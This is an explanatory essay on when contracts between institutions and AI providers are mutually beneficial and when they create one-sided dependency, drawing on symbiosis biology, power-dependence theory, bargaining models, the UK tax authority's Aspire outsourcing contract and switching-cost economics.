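# Mutual Benefit and Dependency Between Human Institutions and AI Providers

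## When an exchange benefits both sides and when one side depends on the other

Companies, hospitals, government agencies and armies buy a growing part of their writing, analysis and programming from a few firms that develop artificial intelligence. These firms, called *AI providers*, train large models, run them in data centres and sell access to them. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The customers discussed here are *institutions*, meaning organisations run by and for people, including states.

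Both sides usually gain from this trade, or they would not sign. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both sides a *mutualism*. A *one-sided dependency* is a relationship that one side could end with little loss and the other only with great loss. The same contract can be both, and a buyer who checks only for the benefit will miss the dependency.

### Who sells, who buys and what each needs

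Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and credited the lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers. The lead could be brief, since Google was about to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, estimated that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them held contracts worth over $1 million a year. It also conservatively estimated that existing customers spend about 40% more with Anthropic each year. This growth could mean that customers find the product increasingly useful, increasingly hard to remove, or both.

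Institutions need the work that AI does, such as code, drafts, summaries, and answers to questions from patients and taxpayers. They could get some of it from employees, older software or another provider, and the better these alternatives are, the harder institutions can bargain.

Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale shows how badly providers need revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account relaying Reuters figures, put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times the previous figure, and its operating loss at more than $8 billion. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years, 80% of it non-cancellable, while many of its large customers had signed no long-term contract. In late October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the computing commitments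 at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Journalists drew opposite warnings from this filing within two days of each other. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, saw the danger to the provider, because its costs stay fixed if demand slows and its customers can leave. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, warned customers about relying on a single supplier. Both can be right, because a provider can depend on its customers as a group while each customer depends on the provider far more than the provider depends on that customer.

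Providers also need computing power, and they rent much of it. Anthropic spreads its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, but contracted capacity may still lack power or permits. When data centres are late, the provider has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more for capacity elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". So the provider has powerful suppliers of its own, some of which sell rival models.

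Institutions can also offer AI providers data and permission to operate. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that established firms may control data that matters greatly for how well AI performs. A hospital's records and an agency's case files are examples of such data. They also note that competition authorities in the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere are watching commercial relationships in the industry. A state that buys AI can therefore also restrict the seller's business.

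### Partners that can live apart and partners that cannot

In biology, a mutualism is an interaction between species that gives each a net benefit. For example, a plant feeds sugar to the fungus on its roots and receives minerals in return. This counts as mutualism only if the minerals are worth more to the plant than the sugar it gives up. The definition doesn't cover what happens to the partners if they separate.

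Biologists call a symbiosis, or close and lasting association between organisms, *obligate* if at least one partner cannot complete its life cycle alone, and *facultative* if the partners can survive and reproduce apart. *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* adds that sometimes only one partner needs the other. A mutualism, in which both partners benefit, can be obligate or facultative. Cicadas and the bacteria that supply their nutrients cannot survive without each other, while legumes and the bacteria that fix nitrogen for them associate in some soils and live apart in others.

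Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, compared published experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants and fungi. Researchers had removed the bacteria in each case, and the study measured the host's dependence by how much its fitness (its survival, size or number of offspring) fell. Removal cut fitness by 52% on average where parents pass the bacteria to their offspring, and by 21% where each generation picks them up afresh. The loss was 43% when the bacteria supplied nutrients and 28% when they supplied defence, though Fisher and colleagues warn that the defence figure may reflect how hard it is to stage a natural attack in a laboratory. In the 54 partnerships whose age they could estimate, hosts in older partnerships were not significantly more dependent.

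The measure also works well for institutions, where it means estimating how much worse an organisation would do without its supplier. The giant tubeworm *Riftia*, an oddity in the data, has a parallel here too. It cannot live without its bacteria, but it takes them from the surrounding sea in every generation and so has no tie to a particular lineage. An institution might likewise be able to switch freely between Anthropic and OpenAI but unable to work without AI. A price rise by one provider would then pose little risk to it, but anything that hit all providers at once could do serious harm.

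Dependence can also vary within a single kind of partnership. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, paired strains of a single-celled animal, *Paramecium bursaria*, with strains of the alga that lives inside it. In some pairs both partners could live apart, in some each needed the other, and in some only one needed the other. Likewise, whether a hospital depends on an AI provider has to be judged for each pair rather than for hospitals and providers in general.

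Partners that start out independent often become dependent by losing abilities. The review *Q&A: Friends (but sometimes foes) within* describes how microbes that settle inside a host shed genes for functions the host already performs, and then can no longer live alone. In laboratory work on amoebae, this happened fast. Besides making separation risky, dependence can make partners less able to adapt. In *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability*, Pauli, Oña and colleagues (2022) bred bacteria that had to trade amino acids to survive and exposed them to rising doses of antibiotics. These bacteria generally adapted less well than bacteria that received the amino acids from the experimenters.

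Unlike a microbe losing a gene, an institution can foresee losing a capability and sign a contract to guard against it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) builds this into a theory of "conditional mutualism", in which rules have to keep the relationship reciprocal and reversible. In the paper's simulations, too little or too much governance produced either domination or a lock-in with weak benefits. The simulations rely on equations that Chakraborty chose and use no data on real organisations. The theory also treats people and AI systems as the partners, whereas an institution buying AI deals with a company that has its own interests, lawyers and prices.

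### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relation and "resides implicitly in the other's dependency". He objected to calling a person or group powerful without adding "over whom". A provider may dominate a small clinic, for example, while depending heavily on the company that rents it computers.

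The definitions are short. The dependence of A on B rises with how much A wants the things that B controls, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, where the cost of going elsewhere counts as part of the difficulty. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson then equates the two: writing P for power and D for dependence,

Pab = Dba and Pba = Dab.

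A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. If A has more power, its advantage is the difference, Pab − Pba. When the difference is zero, each side can still have power over the other, and the more they depend on each other, the more pressure each can apply.

Emerson defined power as a potential that shows only when one side makes a demand the other would rather refuse. A buyer of AI therefore cannot tell from years of stable prices and good service whether the provider has no power over the buyer or has power it has not yet tried to use.

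The weaker side can respond to a demand in two ways. It can make the demand less painful to meet, which Emerson calls cost reduction. For example, a hospital might cut its training budget to pay a higher AI bill and get used to the new arrangement. This leaves the imbalance unchanged and the hospital vulnerable to the next demand. The weaker side can instead change the dependence itself, and the definitions allow exactly four ways to do so. The hospital can want less from the provider, for instance by not using AI for tasks whose interruption it could not tolerate. It can develop alternatives, such as a second provider, staff who still know the work, or an *open-weight model*, whose published parameters let a customer run it without its developer. It can give the provider more reason to want its business, as a showcase or a source of medical data. Or it can join with other hospitals, so that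 the provider has no alternative customers if it rejects their terms.

Emerson described whether desire and availability raise or lower dependence, but not by how much, and he said that how the two combine must be determined case by case. Calculating what a lost alternative costs in money requires a model of bargaining.

### What a lost alternative costs

Suppose a hospital group buys an AI service that drafts clinical notes and codes bills. The service is worth $10 million a year to the group, after it has paid its doctors to check the notes and set money aside for the errors they miss. These deductions matter because, according to Codreanu (2026), nearly all the liability for AI errors stays with the user under present rules. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, the lawyer was sanctioned over citations that a chatbot had invented. *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, Codreanu's paper,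 argues that relying on AI is worthwhile only if the value of its output exceeds the cost of consulting it plus the user's expected liability. This inequality tests for benefit but not for dependency, because it leaves out the provider's price and the buyer's alternatives.

The service costs the provider 2 to supply. Each side also has an *outside option*, which is what it would have if the relationship ended, after the costs of leaving. The hospital's might be a rival model, or typists and older software. The provider's is 0 in this example.

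At any price the two sides together get 10 − 2 = 8, so the price only divides the 8 between them. What they gain *by dealing with each other* is smaller, because each could have had its outside option anyway. This joint gain is the *surplus*:

surplus = value to the buyer − provider's cost − buyer's outside option − provider's outside option.

If the surplus is negative, no price suits both sides and they should not make a deal. If it is positive, each side gets its outside option plus a share of the surplus. The following table shows the result, assuming equal shares, for a hospital with a good alternative and for the same hospital some years later, after the typists have left and the group has rebuilt its records system around the provider's model.

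| | Good alternative | Poor alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's outside option | 6 | 1 |
| Surplus | 2 | 7 |
| Price | 3 | 5.5 |
| Hospital keeps | 7 | 4.5 |
| Hospital's gain over its outside option | 1 | 3.5 |
| Provider's profit | 1 | 3.5 |

In the first column, the surplus is 10 − 2 − 6 − 0 = 2. The hospital gets 6 plus half the surplus, which is 7. Since the service is worth 10 to the hospital, the price is 10 − 7 = 3. In the second column, the surplus is 10 − 2 − 1 − 0 = 7, so the hospital gets 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 and the price is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5.

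The hospital is worse off by 2.5 a year, yet its gain over having no AI has risen from 1 to 3.5. An accountant who asks each year what would happen without the service will correctly report that the contract has become more than three times as valuable. The gain has grown because the hospital would now do worse without the service than it would have before. Benefit and dependency therefore need to be measured separately, since a rise in benefit can be a symptom of dependency.

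The 4.5 is also less than the 6 that the hospital had before it bought any AI. Each renewal is reasonable when it is made, since 4.5 beats 1. But if the old arrangements would have lasted, three years at 7 put the hospital 3 ahead of them in total, and two years at 4.5 erase that gain. Rapid improvement in AI can offset the loss. If the service becomes worth 16 while the outside option falls to 1, the price rises to 8.5 and the hospital keeps 7.5, slightly more than it ever had, though it would have kept 10 with its old alternative intact. A dependent buyer ends up poorer in absolute terms if it loses its alternative faster than the service improves.

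With an equal split, both sides would lose the same amount by parting, 1 each in one column and 3.5 each in the other. The dependency is one-sided before the price changes. While the hospital still pays 3 but has only 1 to fall back on, it would lose 6 by leaving and the provider would lose 1. That gap is the provider's power in Emerson's sense, and the provider uses it when it raises the price to 5.5. A customer is therefore most dependent while the old, low price still holds. The difference in size widens the gap further, since 3.5 million means more to a hospital group than to a company with billions in revenue.

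Competition among providers does not rule out the second column either. If an equally good rival would serve the hospital at cost, the hospital could get 8 minus the cost of switching. With a switching cost worth 7 a year, its outside option is worth only 1, and sellers can price accordingly. This makes *hold-up* possible, in which one side worsens the terms after the other has made investments it cannot use elsewhere.

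Equal shares are an assumption. The outside options only set the range for the price, which is 2 to 4 in the first column and 2 to 9 in the second. A provider that posts a price and refuses to negotiate can push it towards the top of that range. Athey and Scott Morton study this case for a whole economy that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge for both use and access, and if a government caps one fee, it can take the profit through the other. Several large providers compete in 2026, so monopoly is a bad case rather than the current situation. A monopoly would affect wages and national income as well as buyers' bills. These effects are related to the wider hypothesis of *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their work.

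The provider's outside option, so far 0, can also rise or fall, judging by the prospectus figures. When computing power is scarce, the provider can sell the hospital's share to someone else. If that would bring a profit of 3, the price for the dependent hospital rises from 5.5 to 7. When demand falls and the provider has already paid for machines it cannot cancel, losing the hospital saves it nothing. Its outside option is then a loss of 2, and the price falls to 4.5. The situation Kahn worries about for Anthropic therefore lowers the customer's price, at least while capacity is idle.

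### When a threat to leave counts

In the calculation above, the hospital's alternative improves its terms at every level, even if the hospital would never choose that alternative. Game theorists doubt this because a bargainer can call any offer final, but the other side will ignore the threat unless carrying it out would be in the bargainer's interest.

The outcome of bargaining depends largely on why the two sides want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses two reasons in a model of alternating offers. Bargainers may dislike delay, or they may fear that the talks will break down. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches John Nash's solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over a baseline. If they are dividing money that both value alike, and they are equally patient,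 this is an equal split. The baseline depends on which reason for settling applies.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain how the baseline depends on why the two sides want to reach agreement. If they mainly fear that an outside event will end the talks, the baseline is what each side would have after the breakdown, and the hospital table needs no change. If they mainly want to avoid delay, the baseline is what each side gets while the talks continue, and the option to leave matters only if it is worth more than the share its owner would have got anyway.

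In the second case, if the service is off during the talks, both sides get nothing until they agree. They then have 8 to divide, 4 each. A hospital with an outside option of 6 would leave if offered 4, so the provider has to give it 6, at a price of 4. A hospital with an outside option of 1 would not leave, so its threat to do so is not credible, and it gets 4, at a price of 6. The fall in the outside option from 6 to 1 again makes the hospital worse off and raises its gain from the contract, here from 0 to 3. But the hospital's entire loss comes from the fall from 6 to 4. Below 4, changes in the outside option do not affect the price.

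In practice, a buyer may get no discount from keeping a second supplier that is unfit to take over the work. That supplier can still be worth having, because it limits the harm if the service stops for reasons unrelated to price. In the delay model, the last weeks of a contract are also important, because a hospital can wait for an agreement only if its access continues under the old terms during negotiations rather than ending on the expiry date.

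There is some evidence for the stricter rule, which says that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared this rule with the conventional practice of treating outside options as the baseline, and the stricter rule predicted well. The theory is less settled. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein caution that small changes in the procedure matter. If a bargainer can walk out straight after the other side refuses an offer, as on the telephone, a bluff works in some equilibria and fails in others. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea examine a seller who can turn to a second, less eager buyer. The rule predicts a single price, but they show that without further assumptions about behaviour, the seller may get that price or a much higher one.

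A right to cancel is therefore weaker than it sounds. Many of Anthropic's large customers effectively have one because they have no long-term contract. 程 observes that many business customers also want several models, but that replacing one entirely carries migration costs. The right becomes a credible threat only once the customer would be better off cancelling than accepting the provider's terms. A hospital that has run its discharge letters through a second provider's model for a month can judge whether that is the case.

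## Outsourcing: the UK tax authority's computing contract

Institutions bought skilled computing work from outside suppliers long before AI, and some of those contracts lasted long enough to show how bargaining changes over time. From 2004, the British tax authority bought most of its computing under one of the best documented of these contracts, Aspire. Capgemini, a French technology services company, was the main supplier, and Fujitsu and Accenture were its largest subcontractors. The tax authority was originally the Inland Revenue, which merged with HM Customs and Excise in 2005 to become HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). This section uses "HMRC" for both the Inland Revenue and the merged department.

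### A successful change of supplier

The American firm EDS had run most of HMRC's computing since 1994, and Accenture ran NIRS2, the system that records national insurance contributions. As EDS's contract neared its end, other firms saw little chance of beating EDS to the next one. *ASPIRE* (2006), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, describes how HMRC persuaded them to bid. HMRC put £8.6 million towards the bidders' costs, ignored the cost of changing supplier when it compared bids, and then paid £43.3 million for the change.

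This worked, and two bidders stayed in the contest to the end, EDS with Accenture at £2.80 billion and Capgemini at £2.83 billion. HMRC had modelled the cost at about £3.6 billion, so both bids were more than a fifth below its estimate. Capgemini won because HMRC judged its technical offer considerably better.

Capgemini took over the main systems in six months without major disruption, largely because it also took over the people who ran them. Of the 2,928 EDS staff on the contract, 2,811 moved to Capgemini. NIRS2 was harder to take over because HMRC knew little about how the system worked and Accenture's staff were less willing to move. Capgemini ended up hiring Accenture as a subcontractor. HMRC also had to pay £14 million for the right to keep using NIRS2 after Accenture's contract ended.

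The National Audit Office concluded that the public sector had shown it was not locked in to established suppliers, even on contracts this large. But it warned that Aspire could cost more than £6 billion, and that adding the former customs department's systems might make the contract too big for effective competition next time.

### Why the bill grew

By December 2006, a parliamentary committee had heard that Aspire would cost £8.5 billion instead of the planned £3.5 billion, according to The Register's *Christmas comes early for IT supplier* (2006). The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) estimated that HMRC would spend £10.4 billion by June 2017, compared with the £4.1 billion HMRC had used to evaluate Capgemini's bid.

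Most of that increase paid for extra work. HMRC spent £3.0 billion more on new projects and services than it had planned, £2.3 billion on extending the contract by three years, and £1.0 billion on bringing in the customs systems. Future orders had also been underestimated in earlier contracts. The EDS contract had grown from £1 billion to £2.5 billion, and the customs department's contract with Fujitsu from £500 million to £929 million.

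The growth still matters for bargaining power, because a tender tests prices only for the work it lists. After 2004, HMRC did not open any significant part of Aspire to competition. Hodge (2014), chair of the Public Accounts Committee, complained in her statement *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* that HMRC had spent £5 billion without checking whether others could offer a better deal, despite evidence that it was paying above market prices.

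Capgemini and Fujitsu had made a combined profit of £1.2 billion by March 2014. Campaign4Change's *Aspire* (2016), an article on a blog about government computing, compares this with the £500 million originally modelled, and reports a profit margin of 15.8% rather than the modelled 12.3%. At the modelled margin, the £7.9 billion that HMRC had paid by then would have produced nearly £1 billion in profit, so most of the extra profit came from volume and roughly £250 million came from the higher margin. HMRC considered the margin comparable with others in the industry. But the margin may understate what weak competition cost HMRC, since a supplier with no rival also has less reason to keep its own costs down.

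### How a tender turns into a two-party relationship

The economist Oliver Williamson won a Nobel prize for explaining why organisations make some things themselves and buy others. His lecture *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes how competition among several suppliers becomes a relationship between the buyer and one supplier, a change that many buyers overlook when they sign a contract. At the tender, several firms can do the job, and each knows that asking too much will lose it. Once the work begins, the winner acquires knowledge and equipment that are worth much more with this customer than with any other, which Williamson calls *asset specificity*. Some of it exists from the start, and some develops as the supplier's staff learn by doing. The two-party relationship is still in place when the contract comes up for renewal.

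In a profile of Williamson published by UBS, Oliver Hart, another Nobel laureate, explains the idea using the example of a coal mine. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so at first the mine can choose among them. Once one has built there, the mine and the plant are largely stuck with each other.

This need not cost the buyer anything while events go to plan. But Williamson argues that complex contracts are always incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything they would need to cover. In 2004, HMRC could not list every tax change Parliament would make over the following decade. It had to reopen the contract after the merger and again each time the Treasury demanded savings, and by then only one group of suppliers knew its systems. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) gives the results of the three main renegotiations.

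| Renegotiation | What HMRC gained | What HMRC conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Savings | A three-year extension to 2017; its right to withdraw services from the contract |
| 2009 | Savings | Exclusivity for Capgemini and its subcontractors; price comparisons with the market until 2011; part of its claim on excess profits; a minimum level of spending |
| 2011–12 | Savings; a limited right to withdraw services and put them out to tender | Continued exclusivity for Fujitsu; a further part of its claim on excess profits |

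In 2007 and 2009, HMRC accepted a weaker position at the next negotiation in return for lower bills. It could not threaten to give services to a rival without the right to withdraw them, nor could it easily prove that it was paying too much without price comparisons. This was cost reduction in Emerson's sense, except that the imbalance of power got worse.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published* (2015) called these "disastrous concessions" and concluded that suppliers had outmanoeuvred HMRC at key moments. HMRC estimated that its negotiations had saved £750 million by March 2014. Its original entitlement to half of any profit above the 12.3% margin would have been worth perhaps £140 million over the same period. Giving up part of that share for the savings was therefore not obviously foolish, although some of the savings only offset prices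 that had been above market rates. The more serious loss was the right to take work to other suppliers, which is harder to value.

Whether these early rounds were hold-up by the suppliers is also debatable. The National Audit Office attributed them to the pressure HMRC was under to meet its annual budgets, and did not report any threat from Capgemini. Hold-up was clearer when HMRC tried to leave the contract.

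### Judging a price without knowing the work

A customer with only one possible supplier can still dispute a bill if it understands the work. Suppose Capgemini quotes for a change to the income tax system. The price is roughly the number of working days multiplied by a daily rate. HMRC can compare the rate with what other firms charge, but the number of days depends on how many other programs the change affects, and only someone who knows the code can estimate that. If all such people work for Capgemini, HMRC has to accept its estimate or pay an outsider who doesn't know the system either. Without people who know the code, HMRC would also find it harder to replace Capgemini.

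HMRC had been losing this knowledge from the start, partly by choice. Of the fifteen HMRC staff who handled the procurement, only one was still in post soon after the contract began. HMRC also planned to cut its own staff from 30% of the people working on its information technology to nearer 20%. It then took 18 months to form an overall view of how the contract was performing. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had depended too heavily on its suppliers' technical ability from 2004 to 2012, which limited its control over the commercial side. More than 80% of projects changed in scope, time or budget after the two sides had agreed terms, which made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account.

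HMRC could compare Aspire's cost with its own model, which had estimated £3.6 billion before the contract began. After the first year, HMRC updated the model and found that Aspire had cost £71.8 million less than predicted. This is weak evidence of a good price, because both finalists had bid more than a fifth below the model's estimate when they had to compete.

NIRS2 also fits the pattern. It was the system HMRC understood least, and Accenture's annual profit margin on it ranged from 25.9% to 39.7% after 2000, while EDS's margins on the main contract ranged from 13.5% to 26.5%. But NIRS2 was a much smaller contract, and one comparison can't show why the margins differed.

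An organisation can lose its ability to judge a supplier when the people with the knowledge leave or move to the supplier, even if none of them forgets anything. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, concluded from Aspire that the client in any contract must keep "the independent expertise to challenge the supplier".

### Leaving, and what HMRC still buys

By 2011, HMRC accepted that Aspire no longer suited it. In January 2012, Capgemini agreed in principle that HMRC should manage Fujitsu and Accenture directly, but the change took three years to put into effect. In November 2014, HMRC planned to leave Aspire completely by June 2017 and to take on up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff. Capgemini gave non-binding agreement to a complete exit the following month.

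Then another government department announced that it would extend its computing contract. Capgemini argued that government policy on extensions had changed and that its agreement with HMRC was no longer balanced. Capgemini would now release some services early only if HMRC extended others. HMRC had little more than two years left and no replacement in place, and over £500 billion of annual tax revenue depended on the systems. By November 2015, HMRC planned to extend six services for three years and take on far fewer staff.

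HMRC retreated partly because of Capgemini, but also because ministers had approved only the first stage of bringing staff in-house and HMRC wanted stable systems while it met new savings targets. The National Audit Office reported that the deals made by other public bodies had strengthened Capgemini's negotiating position. HMRC's threat to leave had depended partly on a common government policy of refusing extensions, and other departments could weaken that policy without consulting HMRC.

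HMRC estimated that its earlier plan was worth £565 million over the life of the programme, after subtracting costs and adjusting for time, and that the new plan was worth between £233 million and £374 million. Most of the difference of roughly £190 million to £330 million was profit and overheads that HMRC would go on paying to suppliers. HMRC thought the lower risk to tax collection justified the retreat.

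The first 228 staff and contractors transferred in December 2015. HMRC set up a government-owned company to employ them because it needed to offer attractive pay to people who knew its older systems, and it did not want that pay to set a precedent for the civil service. HMRC still had to rebuild its own skills. An assessment of about two-thirds of its computing workforce found that, on average, people lacked a quarter of the skills their jobs required.

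HMRC expected the whole replacement to cost up to £700 million and to save about £200 million a year by 2020–21, so three and a half years of full savings would cover the cost. It expected three-quarters of the savings to come from cutting suppliers' profits and overheads. In July 2016, MPs found that HMRC was in a better position than in January 2015 but still had important decisions to make, according to Wired-Gov's *Taxpayers must not bear brunt of new HMRC spending cuts*.

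The last extensions were due to end in 2020, but HMRC continued to depend on Fujitsu after that. HMRC's official notice *Data Centre Services & Project Services* (2025) records a £220.3 million contract with Fujitsu, awarded without competition in June 2025. HMRC said that the applications run on Fujitsu's equipment in Fujitsu's data centres, and that some rely on Fujitsu's intellectual property, so no other firm could provide the service until HMRC had moved them. HMRC also gave Fujitsu a three-year contract to host the system that collects income tax from people who file their own returns. That system runs in an environment that Fujitsu owns, and HMRC called the award "the only option" until it could move the system elsewhere.

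HMRC has been trying to leave Fujitsu. Find Tender's *Data Centre Exit* is the official record of another procurement, whose main aim is to move HMRC out of three data centres that Fujitsu hosts. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon Web Services was the only bidder and won the contract. HMRC was under public pressure to drop Fujitsu, whose software was at the centre of the Post Office scandal, so a lack of motive is unlikely to explain the delay. Another HMRC procurement record lists older applications, including those for inheritance tax and student loans, that needed consolidating or modernising before HMRC could offer them to competing suppliers.

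HMRC also still buys from Capgemini and Accenture. In December 2025, it awarded Capgemini £960,680 of design work on the corporation tax system, according to an HMRC notice (2026). Capgemini also won the contract for HMRC's new contact centre, as Computer Weekly reported, and now supplies it with AI for customer service. HMRC's spending records for July 2026 show payments for project work to Accenture and to its competitor Cognizant. ITPro's *HMRC continues digital transformation drive with Capgemini AI deal* mentions a separate £175 million contract with Quantexa, a British AI firm. Buying again from an old supplier does not necessarily show dependency, though in Fujitsu's case HMRC itself said that it had no alternative.

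### The case for outsourcing

The National Audit Office judged Aspire an appropriate way to handle complex technical problems while limiting risk, and did not conclude that HMRC should have done the work itself. The time each HMRC employee lost to computer failures fell from 2,736 minutes in 2007–08 to 387 in 2013–14. HMRC's operating costs fell by 30% between 2006–07 and 2013–14, and projects under Aspire were central to that. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from outsourcing, because there is no record of how an in-house service would have done over the same years.

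The usual arguments for outsourcing are scale and specialist skill. A large supplier can keep experts busy across many customers, whereas a single department might need them for only a few months a year. HMRC also had reason to doubt its ability to manage the work. According to the Public Accounts Committee, HMRC's own failings led to the loss of nearly £1 billion in tax when it used a supplier outside Aspire to centralise its tax databases.

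Williamson argues that standard goods and services belong in the market, where suppliers have strong incentives to perform. In-house production becomes more attractive as the work requires more specific knowledge and costly surprises become more likely. Its drawbacks include weaker incentives and more internal politics. By this reasoning, a tax authority can safely buy standard laptops but should be much more careful about buying the software that calculates tax.

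Williamson reports that researchers had tested the theory more than 800 times by 2006, with broadly supportive results. But its central prediction is about which work organisations buy and which they keep, so these results do not establish that outsourcing generally raises costs or erodes skill. There is even less evidence on British public procurement. Rees and Forrester (2023), in *Lessons for anyone involved in public procurement*, drew on 30 National Audit Office reports and found that the government cannot show how well competition is working. Aspire was also not unusually profitable for its time. For example, the National Audit Office found target margins of 7% to 19% in the health service's national computing programme. Aspire is good evidence of how a buyer loses bargaining power, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens.

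### What changes when the supplier sells AI

Much of this applies to AI. An institution that invites bids for an AI service can't list everything it will want in five years, and bidders won't compete on the price of what it leaves out. If use grows as it did under Aspire, the institution will buy most of its AI after the competition has ended. It will also be tempted to trade long-term rights for a discount whenever its budget is tight.

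The biggest difference is how a customer can leave. Both of HMRC's exits relied on moving staff. A technician who worked for EDS in 2003 could work for Capgemini in 2004 and for HMRC's own company at the end of 2015, taking knowledge of the tax systems to each employer. An AI provider has no such staff to transfer. If a model does the work, the ability to do it is in the model's parameters, which the provider normally keeps. The customer can take back its data and documents, but to do the work itself it will need employees who still know how, or an open-weight model and people able to run it.

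In another respect, AI should be easier to replace. A general-purpose model is not specific to any one customer, so a rival's model may be able to take over much of the work without the years of learning that made EDS hard to displace. The specific parts are those the customer and provider build around the model, such as detailed instructions, links to internal records and tests of whether the answers are good enough. Williamson points out that specificity is partly a design choice, since a buyer can accept a more standard product that performs somewhat worse. An institution that owns its instructions and tests can try them on another model. It may get better results by letting the provider customise a private version, but it cannot move that version to another provider.

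AI could also help customers judge prices. In 2009, HMRC had few people who could read its suppliers' code and challenge an estimate. A customer can now use a second provider's model to examine the code and estimate how much work a change should take. But the two models' estimates may differ, and then the customer needs someone on its own staff who can tell which is right.

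## Platform lock-in: VMware customers and cloud computing

HMRC found it hard to leave its suppliers because the suppliers' staff knew its systems. A software company can keep a customer without supplying any staff. The customer's own employees learn the product, connect other programs to it and store records in its format, and they would have to do much of this again with a new supplier. The *switching cost* is the money, time and performance a customer loses by changing supplier. *Lock-in* occurs when this cost keeps a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

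### Low prices first, high prices later

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) set out the simplest economic model of switching costs, with two identical sellers, one customer and two periods. The sellers cannot commit in advance to a second-period price.

Suppose either seller would spend 100 per period to serve the customer, and switching would cost the customer 30. In the second period, the rival offers 100, since it would lose money at any lower price. With the switching cost, that offer comes to 130, so the current seller can charge up to 130 and keep the customer. Both sellers foresee this profit of 30 when they compete for the first sale, and each is willing to lose up to 30 to win it, which pushes the first price towards 70. At that price, the customer pays 70 + 130 = 200 over both periods, the same as if switching were free.

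The customer breaks even only if the sellers forecast the switching cost correctly. Suppose they expect 30, but the customer connects far more programs to the product than anyone predicted, and the cost grows to 80. The supplier can now charge up to 180. The customer got a discount of only 30 at the start, so it pays 250 in total.

| Expected switching cost | Actual switching cost | First price | Later price | Total paid |
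|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| 30 | 80 | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| 80 | 30 | 20 | 130 | 150 |

In this model, a high switching cost does not harm the customer if the sellers foresee it, because they then offer a larger discount. The customer loses if the cost rises unexpectedly after the first sale and gains if it falls unexpectedly, for example because someone invents a cheap way to convert the customer's files.

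Real customers usually do worse than this. Sellers may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, and a very low first price may attract people who never buy again. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of cheap printers with expensive ink, which lead people to buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. Customers who look ahead can also weaken competition for the first sale. They know that a firm with a large market share will charge more later, so a low price today attracts fewer of them (Klemperer 1987, *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*).

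Most theoretical models imply that switching costs raise sellers' profits. In 2005, Klemperer found limited laboratory evidence for this but little convincing evidence from real markets. There is better evidence that customers stay with their suppliers. Farrell and Klemperer cite research which found that American federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing supplier, even after the researcher allowed for other reasons to choose it.

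How much a locked-in customer pays also depends on what rivals offer to people who switch. In the two-period model, the rival offers no discount in the second period because it has no later sales. In a market that continues, a rival expects to keep a new customer for years and may offer an introductory price. Farrell and Klemperer work out this case for a market with free entry. Suppose sellers value each future period at 90% of the one before, which allows for interest and the chance that the customer disappears. With the same supply cost of 100 and switching cost of 30, new customers pay 73 and established ones pay 103. A seller loses 27 on the first sale and recovers it at 3 a period. The two prices still differ by the switching cost, but competition for switchers keeps the higher one close to the supply cost.

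Such competition isn't guaranteed. In the model in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the firm that already has customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival. New firms can easily enter such a market, but established customers may benefit little when they do.

### VMware under a new owner

VMware's software lets one physical server run many *virtual machines*, each of which works like a separate computer. Large organisations have built their backup, security and networking around it. Broadcom, an American chip and software company, completed its purchase of VMware in November 2023, according to Petri's *Enterprises Rethink Virtualization Roadmaps as VMware Pricing Fears Persist*.

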